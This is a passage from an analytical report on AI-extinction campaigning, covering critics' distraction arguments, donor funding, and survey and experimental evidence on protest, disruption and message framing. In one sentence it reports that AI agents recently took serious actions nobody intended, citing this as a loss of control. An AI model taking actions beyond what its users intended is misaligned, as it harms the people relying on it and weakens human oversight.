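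Opponents of the movement often quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, in which he argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was writing about governments enforcing an international agreement. People can reasonably find that proposal reckless, since it accepts some risk of war, but it gives no authority to private individuals. States claim the right to enforce treaties and laws because they are accountable, at least in principle, to the people they govern, and someone who attacks an engineer has no such accountability.

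## The case against campaigning on extinction at all

Stop AI, PauseAI and ControlAI disagree about methods, but all three want more people to worry about extinction. Some critics think spreading this worry is a mistake, whatever the method. AI ethics scholars object that it hides the harm AI is already doing. Technology investors fear it will delay life-saving inventions, and a third group thinks campaigning makes people worse at judging risks.

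### The distraction argument

In 2021 Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their colleagues published a paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the Future of Life Institute cited it two years later in the pause letter. The researchers promptly rejected the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but complained that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gaining more power.

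They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language encourages people to trust a chatbot's output and makes the machine seem responsible for what its makers do. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

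Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, similarly noted that campaigners like to compare AI with nuclear weapons, yet nobody talks about a bomb as if it made its own decisions. She was a guest on a May 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), which mocked a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted.

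Gebru adds that the story suits the industry. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the billionaires who fund AI have long been the ones warning about it. She interprets their warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused company heads of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly complains that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons.

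This explains the company heads' warnings better than the campaigners'. An executive who warns of extinction while building the technology deserves suspicion, and frightening talk may well help a company as long as no binding law follows. But the bill that ControlAI drafted for Alex Sobel would make building superintelligence a crime rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

Recent events have also undercut the claim that powerful AI is imaginary. When David Krueger told Sanders's panel that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code, Hanna called it "bullshit". AI does now write most of the code at those companies, and over the summer AI agents took serious actions that nobody had intended. This does not show that extinction is likely, but losing control of an AI system is no longer purely hypothetical.

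The distraction argument also depends on two causal claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates. Talk of extinction would have to cause the hype and investment, and these would then have to draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

### What the Zurich experiments found

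In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

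Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

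As campaigners would hope, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

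| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

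If the distraction argument were right, the changes should be falls, but six of the seven are rises, including the only clear result, from Study 1. The exception is a drop in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the larger Study 3, but that study had no British participants, so the experiments can't rule out some distraction in Britain.

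The participants were volunteers from the survey platform Prolific, balanced for ideology and gender but not a random sample. They read five headlines once, which may work differently from years of news coverage. More importantly, people filling in a rating scale can rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The finding is therefore evidence against distraction among readers, but little evidence about distraction in parliaments, newsrooms or foundations, a limit that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes drew the suitably modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

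Sanders, for example, has pursued both. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, criticised him for repeating warnings about superintelligence and his Senate committee for using ChatGPT to estimate job losses. But she supported the committee's proposals for a 32-hour working week, a "robot tax" and stronger unions. His fear of extinction evidently hadn't stopped him from working on labour policy, though one senator's record doesn't show how a whole legislature divides its time.

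### Donors on both sides

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, thinks the panic is partly a business. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* borrows a distinction from the history of Prohibition between Baptists, who wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers, who welcomed the ban because they profited from it. He counts professional AI safety researchers among the bootleggers, since people pay them "to be doomers". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, estimated that year that the field had received half a billion dollars from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

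The charge reached the street protests in September 2026, when *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) described a small but vocal group marching outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Matching T-shirts are weak evidence of a wealthy backer, and the funding records are more informative.

Critics are right that a few rich people, such as Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Vitalik Buterin, pay for much of the work. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021. The article also reports that some early signatures on the pause letter were fake, including one for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began checking each new name.

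Some of these donors also have money in the industry. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, were early investors in Anthropic. That might give them a reason to go easy on the company rather than manufacture a panic. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and wants "humanists" to lead instead.

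The other side also has plenty of money. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, the political network opposed to tighter rules. The network's fund was more than 160 times PauseAI's total spending since 2023, though smaller than the Future of Life Institute's endowment. AI companies can also pay lobbyists out of their ordinary budgets.

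Public opinion has not closely followed donors' spending on advertisements and salaries. Concern about AI in Pew's surveys has hardly changed since August 2023, although the campaigns have grown. The source of a warning also doesn't determine whether it is true. Warnings from people whose salaries come from Moskovitz aren't refuted by that funding, just as Andreessen's investments don't refute his optimism.

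### Delayed cures and the race with China

Andreessen's other objection is moral. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". On this view, if AI will soon cure diseases, a pause would cause the deaths of people those cures would have saved, even though nobody could identify them.

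A rough calculation shows when this objection holds. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion or so people die each year, or roughly 0.7%. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A one-year pause would then lead to about as many deaths, on average, as adding 0.7 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 10% should therefore accept the pause if it would bring the risk down to 9.3%, but someone who puts it at 0.1% should refuse, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose.

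More realistic assumptions favour the campaigners. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, reducing extinction risk by 0.07 percentage points would be enough to justify a one-year pause. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for pausing. Medical researchers could continue to use existing AI systems during a pause. But a ten-year pause would mean ten times as many preventable deaths, and a pause that made AI no safer would have no benefit to justify them. Campaigners therefore need to explain how researchers would use the time.

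Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* describes a different harm, arguing that employers are hiring fewer junior workers because politicians have told them AI will replace those workers. That may be a fair criticism of job-loss warnings, but warnings of human extinction give employers no obvious reason to hire fewer graduates.

Andreessen also wrote in his earlier essay that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. This is a strong argument against a halt by the United States alone, but PauseAI doesn't ask for one. It works against a treaty only if China would refuse to sign or would cheat. Two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, took part in Sanders's panel on international cooperation. Their participation shows some willingness to talk, though scholars can't commit their government.

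Bender doubts the comparison with nuclear treaties for another reason. Those governments made promises about their own weapons, whereas in an AI treaty they would be promising to control private companies. But states have made that kind of promise before, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to restrict chemicals that private firms were making and selling. The involvement of private companies therefore doesn't rule out a treaty on AI, although checking what happens inside a data centre may be harder.

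### Whether campaigning damages judgement

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI, working on AI safety, when he published *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in March 2023. He wrote that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world, and that he had never read of one who had doubts. In his view, they made the world burn more fossil fuel and so helped to cause the climate crisis. An AI campaigner who feels the same certainty might be making the same kind of mistake.

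Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how this can happen in a 2007 essay, *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. He wrote that in politics "arguments are soldiers", and that people support every argument on their own side because attacking a bad one feels like treachery. Campaigning adds to the pressure, because an organiser who tells a crowd that the danger is perhaps 10%, with wide uncertainty, will probably recruit fewer people than one who says everyone is going to die.

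Aaronson's example is a warning, but it doesn't show how often movements are wrong. Campaigners against leaded petrol were also sure of themselves, and they were right. A fair test would select movements without regard to their results and compare them with experts who gave advice in private.

Research on forecasting partly supports the critics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over many years for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and found that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. But the obscure experts were not good forecasters either, and the group as a whole did worse than simple statistical rules.

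Quiet discussion did not produce agreement about AI either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and forecasters with excellent records debated existential risks for months, with prizes for accuracy and without a public audience. At the end, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster at 0.38%. Both groups were too cautious about AI's progress. They gave it less than a one in ten chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that year.

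The history of nuclear power also gives a reason to doubt the experts. Reviewers found that a reassuring official study of reactor safety had greatly understated the uncertainty, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Publicity probably makes people more certain than they should be. Private advisers escape some of that pressure, but they have to please funders and keep their access to officials, and outsiders rarely learn about their mistakes. Campaigners could reduce the risk of overconfidence by giving probabilities and saying in advance what evidence would change their minds.

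### Joint declarations and refusals

Campaigners and some critics of industry now work together on matters that don't require agreement about extinction. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the clearest case. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) lists faith groups, conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive organisations among the declaration's backers. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the 34 principles cover corporate accountability and concentrated power, two of the main concerns in the "Stochastic Parrots" statement. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded, includes more than 50 organisations. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that Jacob Coxon would appear at an event with Sanders and Steve Bannon.

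Émile Torres, a prominent critic who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult", supports the radical group Stop AI. Torres appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast and posted a photo in one of its T-shirts, Transformer reports. Torres can support Stop AI because it is just as hostile to effective altruists and wants to stop the companies outright.

Bender, Hanna and Maréchal still refuse to ally with extinction campaigners. When Max Tegmark boasted of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", Hanna responded with "endless screaming". Maréchal thinks progressives who ally with effective altruists wrongly assume that the enemy of their enemy is their friend. In *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (Maréchal, 2026), she also criticises colleagues for judging policy proposals as if American politics were normal, so she would find it hard to accept an alliance with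 Bannon on any subject.

More civility would not remove this disagreement. Tegmark's group can sign a demand for corporate liability without conceding anything, but Bender and Hanna think belief in superintelligence is itself one of the harms, so sharing a platform with Tegmark would mean publicly supporting a belief they oppose.

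## Do protests win support, and does disruption cost it?

The cases for lawful marches and for blockades both depend on how people who don't take part react. Social scientists have studied those reactions in other movements, but a protest's effect is hard to isolate because protests tend to grow where opinion is already changing. A town with a big march and a surprising election result might have voted the same way without the march.

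### Rallies, rain and votes

Researchers can use rain to estimate the effect of protest size. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against high taxes and government spending. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had a similar chance of April rain but stayed dry. Rain cut attendance by about half. Because the weather was random, later political differences between the wet and dry counties should reflect the size of the rallies.

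In the 2010 House elections, the Republican vote was higher by about 1% of the population in counties where it had not rained on the day of the Tea Party rallies, while the Democratic vote hardly differed. Rain had kept about 0.08% of the population away from the rallies, so the Republicans seem to have lost about 12 votes for each missing protester. In a survey eighteen months after the rallies, strong support for the Tea Party averaged 12% and was nearly 6 points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones. Members of Congress from the dry districts also voted more conservatively, although their earlier records had been similar.

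Twelve votes per protester is hard to take literally. The calculation assumes that rain affected politics only by keeping people at home, but wet rallies also got less newspaper coverage, which may have had its own effect. The researchers' estimate for the whole country, 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes, is only about seven per protester. The effect probably wasn't due to chance, though, because when they repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, they never found a combined effect as large.

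Madestam and colleagues found no sign that the effect of rally-day weather faded. It should have faded if rallies worked only by letting politicians judge public opinion from the size of the crowd, because politicians soon get better information about what voters think. The researchers think the rallies introduced local activists to one another, and that these activists then set up groups and persuaded their acquaintances. A dry day in 2009 roughly doubled turnout at the next year's local rally. These findings support PauseAI's emphasis on organisers more than its hope that a large crowd will impress politicians.

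AI marches have been far smaller in total than the Tea Party protests. The average Tea Party rally drew 815 people, not far below the 1,000 or so reported at PauseAI's rally in November 2026, but the Tea Party held more than 500 rallies on one day. If 1,000 British marchers brought 12 votes each, that would be 12,000 votes, or about 18 in each constituency. Tea Party supporters could also vote Republican, whereas British MPs who want to restrict superintelligence belong to several parties, so voters worried about AI have no obvious party to support.

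The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that violence reversed their effect. He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties farther away. In counties where about 90% of residents were white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests where protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

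Wasow also used rainfall to study the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. He estimated that the riots lowered the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points, though simpler comparisons gave a loss of less than 2 points. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there were few riots, had no clear effect on the vote. He also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the riots, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

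Wasow's evidence on nonviolent protest is weaker than his evidence on the riots, because it relies on comparing similar counties rather than on chance variation in the weather. It also can't settle the argument between PauseAI and Stop AI, because nonviolent civil rights protests included illegal sit-ins. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos advised caution about applying the results today, because racial tension in the period Wasow studied was near its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

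Opinion polls from those years offer more encouraging evidence that protest can make the public see an issue as important, at least in the short run. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, a year of mass protest, 48% did. The figure then fell almost as quickly, so campaigners who want a law may have only months to get it passed.

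### The 3.5% rule

Activists often say that no government can withstand a movement once 3.5% of the population joins it. One organiser told Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that the figure had become "kind of a golden rule". The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, who had collected data with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. According to the activist resource Commons Library, every campaign had a "maximalist" aim, such as overthrowing a government or winning independence. Chenoweth counted attendance at each campaign's largest single event and found that no campaign had failed once attendance reached 3.5% of the population.

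Chenoweth has since heavily qualified the rule, writing in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024) that it describes past movements and doesn't guarantee that future ones will succeed. Bahrain's movement failed even though more than 6% of the population joined it at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so the threshold isn't necessary either. Chenoweth also warns that nobody knows whether the rule will hold for movements that deliberately try to meet it. Crowds that size used to result from years of organising and wide public sympathy, and a group that gathered one more quickly might lack both. Nonviolent campaigns in general have also become less effective, a decline that began before the pandemic, according to *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*.

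Britain has nearly 70 million people, so the 3.5% threshold would be about 2.4 million. That is 8,000 times the size of the London march of February 2026, which drew about 300 people, and 2,400 times the size of PauseAI's November rally. PauseAI UK's most hopeful plan is for a million marchers, which would still be only 1.4% of the population.

These numbers need not discourage campaigners, because the rule is based on campaigns against autocrats and occupying armies, not campaigns to pass laws. Dictators depend on soldiers, officials and business owners who obey them, and an enormous crowd can persuade these people to change sides. An elected government that doesn't want to regulate AI can let the crowd march, keep its majority in parliament and wait for the next election. In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Matthews (2020) criticised Extinction Rebellion on these grounds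 for using the rule to promise success in a liberal democracy.

A pause would also need the agreement of foreign governments, which British protesters can't vote out. But ordinary legislation may need far fewer people. About 0.3% of the population, or 200,000 people, wrote to their MPs for Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, and Parliament passed the law they wanted.

### The activist's dilemma

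In 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff described an "activist's dilemma" in which moderate protests struggle to get attention, while extreme ones get it but turn people against the protesters. They used "extreme" for protests that are very disruptive, harmful to others, or both, which includes blocking a motorway as well as vandalism.

In most later experiments, disruption made the protest group less popular, but results differ on how it affected the cause. In a study described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Jarren Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain to read about either a peaceful climate rally or climate activists who blockaded a building and spray-painted it. Both samples thought the blockaders more immoral and supported them less. But British participants who read about the blockade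 ended up more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act, than those who read about the rally.

It made no difference whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shopping centre. This gives Stop AI little reason to expect that people will forgive a blockade more readily when it inconveniences only the targeted company.

Disruption might also help other groups through the radical flank effect. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes a study by the sociologist Herbert Haines of donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations as radical ones became active. But he couldn't observe what they would have given without the radicals, and they may have given more for other reasons.

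Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Two of the three researchers had also co-written the paper on the activist's dilemma. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a moderate one, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw animal blood and entrails on delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocated violence.

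In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, which used a longer scale, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical group in the animal rights experiment lost 0.95 points of support, about four times what the moderate group gained.

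The first group's radical demands alone had no clear effect on support for the moderate group. This suggests that Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does not make PauseAI's call for a pause look more reasonable by comparison. The first group's radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when its demands were moderate, but by only 0.05 points when its demands were radical too. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, Stop AI's disruptive tactics may do little to raise support for PauseAI, because Stop AI's demands are also radical.

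*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment with less favourable results. In a representative sample of 8,001 French people, researchers compared a control group with people who read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the protesting group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were greater when the protest was more extreme. The protests did not increase support for a moderate climate group.

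Assuming a roughly equal split between the groups, the French sample was easily large enough to detect an effect of the size Simpson and colleagues found, so the two studies do conflict. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast, because people read about the moderate group immediately after the radical one.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best evidence for a radical flank effect outside the laboratory comes from Britain. In November 2022, supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had advance notice and arranged for YouGov to survey 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before the protests began. YouGov contacted the same people again from 14 November, and 1,415 responded. Support for Friends of the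 Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% between the two surveys.

A rise of 2.6 percentage points, or a net change of about 37 people in a sample of 1,415, is weak evidence by itself. Two surveys of different people would often differ by that much by chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.7 points. This survey questioned the same people twice, which makes the comparison more precise. Average support rose from 4.35 to 4.41 on the survey's rating scale, a statistically significant change (p = 0.03).

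But even if the change was real, Just Stop Oil may not have caused it. There was no comparison group, because everyone had lived through the same two weeks. The United Nations climate conference, COP27, also ran from 6 to 18 November. Support for climate policies rose by 0.21 points over the same period, more than three times the rise for Friends of the Earth. The researchers attribute most of the increase in policy support to coverage of the conference, which could have helped Friends of the Earth too.

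The researchers therefore looked at how individuals had changed. If the motorway protests helped Friends of the Earth, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, and they had. Each additional point of awareness went with about 0.09 more points of support, a link that would be very unlikely to appear by chance (p = 0.007). The conference can't easily explain this, because people who had simply seen more climate news should also have become keener on climate policies. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with slightly less support for those policies, if anything.

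The link with awareness makes the result persuasive, but it also implies a smaller effect. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying that by the 0.09-point rise in support associated with each point of awareness gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. If the same fraction applies to the headline figure, the protests account for slightly less than one percentage point. This estimate is rough because people who had already heard of Just Stop Oil may have reacted to the protests without becoming more aware of it.

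The survey didn't randomly assign people to hear about the protests, either, so someone who began following environmental groups that fortnight might have warmed to Friends of the Earth anyway. It also asked about both groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them, as in the laboratory.

Ostarek and colleagues published the study in Nature Sustainability in 2024. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites it in support of the disruptive groups the fund pays for. The review gives the rise as 50.4% to 53.7%, which are the figures for Friends of the Earth's goals.

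### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears when we separate support for the disruptive group, support for moderate groups in the same movement, and support for the policy they all want. The table lists these outcomes separately for the studies of disruption. A dash means that the outcome was not among a study's main results.

| Study | Disruptive group | Moderate group | Cause or policy |
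|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, online experiments | Less support | More support | – |
| Social Change Lab, November 2022 surveys | – | More support as awareness rose | No clear link with awareness |
| Nylund and colleagues, British experiment | Less support | – | More concern about climate change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics*, French experiment | Less support | No change | Less support for policies |

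People can dislike protesters without turning against their goals. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*, an earlier Social Change Lab study, found that in April 2022, while activists were blockading oil depots, only 18% of respondents supported the protests and 56% opposed them, but support for limits on fossil fuels did not fall. Roger Hallam's theory predicts this result. The French experiment is the main evidence against his theory, and it is hard to dismiss because it is the largest of these studies and randomly assigned people to read about different protests.

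Experiments and surveys also measure different things. An experimenter can isolate a blockade's effect by having every participant read about it, but the description is usually short and neutral. Outside experiments, people learn about protests from newspapers, whose coverage reflects their own views. *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a University of Hamburg summary, describes German coverage of the Last Generation, a climate group known for blocking roads. Reports on the group were mostly about extremism and crime, whereas reports on the Fridays for Future school strikers usually mentioned their demands.

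People also tend to read about one protest at a time, so they can rarely compare a moderate group with a radical one. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) imitated this by showing each of 1,907 British participants a single report. Participants could then give up to £2 of their earnings from the experiment to a climate charity. Hostile wording seemed to reduce donations slightly, but the result just missed statistical significance. In an exploratory analysis of the neutral reports, participants judged radical tactics less acceptable and less effective, and these judgements were associated with lower donations.

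Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used real news articles to make the test more realistic. The researchers collected every mainstream British article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and chose 100 at random, giving those with more readers a higher chance of selection. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems and slightly more likely to support environmental policies, but less likely to call themselves environmentalists.

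These preliminary results don't distinguish percentages from percentage points, so a 13% rise in salience from a base of 13% could mean a rise to 26% or to under 15%. Only the larger change would clearly exceed the margin of error in samples of this size, so salience seems to have doubled. But anyone who has just read about the environment is likely to mention it, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. Policy support rose 3% and environmentalist identity fell 5%. On a simple comparison of the two groups, even a rise of 3 percentage points would be within the margin of error, so the gain in policy support is less certain than the post's title suggests. The researchers asked twelve colleagues which change mattered more. Six leaned towards policy support, one chose identity, and five thought it too uncertain to say.

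Timing could explain more of the differences between these findings. Nearly all the experiments measured opinion minutes after people read something, and the surveys measured it within weeks. A commenter on the April 2022 study suggested that a backlash might take longer. The researchers thought that a serious backlash would have begun to show during the disruption, but agreed that their surveys could have missed it. The Tea Party study followed people and politicians for a year and a half, but no comparable study shows whether a blockade's effects on opinion last.

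Recruitment matters more than average opinion to a small group like Stop AI. During the April 2022 protests, the share of people willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, though the evidence for an increase was weak (p = 0.09). In France, disruption made people less willing to join. The few admirers Hallam is counting on could be too few to affect these averages, but his theory works only if they join.

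### What is different about AI

These experiments and surveys concern climate change, animal rights and civil rights, and their results may not apply to campaigns against AI. After the M25 protests, 92% of people surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas the groups campaigning on AI are much newer and smaller. Social Change Lab suspects that a radical group helps moderates most in a large movement where people can easily tell the two apart, which supports Leicht's doubts about radical groups in AI. If the public doesn't distinguish Stop AI from PauseAI, Stop AI's unpopularity is more likely to spread to PauseAI than to make PauseAI look reasonable.

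Attention probably helps AI campaigners more than it helps climate campaigners. Climate change was already familiar in Britain, and Social Change Lab thought concern about it might be too high to rise much further. Many people are worried about AI but rarely rank it as their top concern, so a protest that reminds them of it could do more good. Their opinions are presumably also less settled, so bad publicity could do more harm. Just Stop Oil's protests showed signs of polarising people, with sceptics becoming a little more hostile to climate policies and sympathisers a little keener. AI has not yet divided the political parties in this way.

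Stop AI mostly inconveniences the staff of AI companies, not commuters. Social Change Lab guessed that the oil depot blockades provoked less hostility than the motorway protests because they disrupted fewer people's daily lives. But Nylund found no advantage in targeting a company, and in France the extreme protests that reduced support for the cause included occupying an office building.

The evidence is clearest on violence. Wasow found that it reversed the electoral benefit of protest. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups sometimes help moderates and sometimes harm them, but that harm is more likely when violence is involved. In Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment, however, the moderates gained support even though the radical group sometimes advocated violence.

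Researchers could test the effects of AI protests directly and cheaply by randomly assigning people to read real news reports about a Stop AI blockade, a lawful PauseAI march, or AI with no protest. They could then ask participants their views of both groups and of a pause, and ask again a few months later. A national survey before and after a blockade would probably miss any effect, because too few people would have heard of it.

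## Extinction or present harms: which message moves people?

ControlAI and MIRI lead their campaigns with extinction. Others who share their fear would rather start with AI's effects on jobs and children, which already worry far more people, and bring up extinction later.

### The case for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case at length in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. They argue that governments tend to follow voters on issues voters rank highly and leave the rest to officials and industry. AI ranks low, so they think somebody has to make voters care about it. They add that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement.

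Three psychological barriers may make warnings about extinction less persuasive. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that people become defensive when reminded of death, so a slogan like "everyone dies" may catch their attention but then lead them to dismiss the warning. People also underestimate exponential growth, which may make forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with risks they can relate to their own lives, such as a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, than with an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

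Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these barriers operate in the case of AI. The first barrier fits poorly with the Zurich experiments, where headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe. The effect of the 1983 television film *The Day After* is also hard to reconcile with the barriers, because it changed opinion about nuclear war, a threat that was both deadly and abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it implies that the main obstacle is the lack of a precedent, which a future event could supply.

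In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

The foundation used the same survey to sort people into twenty groups by attitude, and identified two as promising recruits. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, use AI enthusiastically and fear for their jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are more affluent and slightly older, think their own jobs are fairly safe, and worry about future generations. This larger group doesn't fit the theory that people act mainly on dangers to themselves. Campaigners might reach it by talking about humanity's future.

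### The message test

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the strongest and weakest as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

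A theme scored above zero if people picked its messages as strongest more often than as weakest. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and weapons of mass destruction scored modestly above zero. The other three themes scored below zero, with existential risk lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

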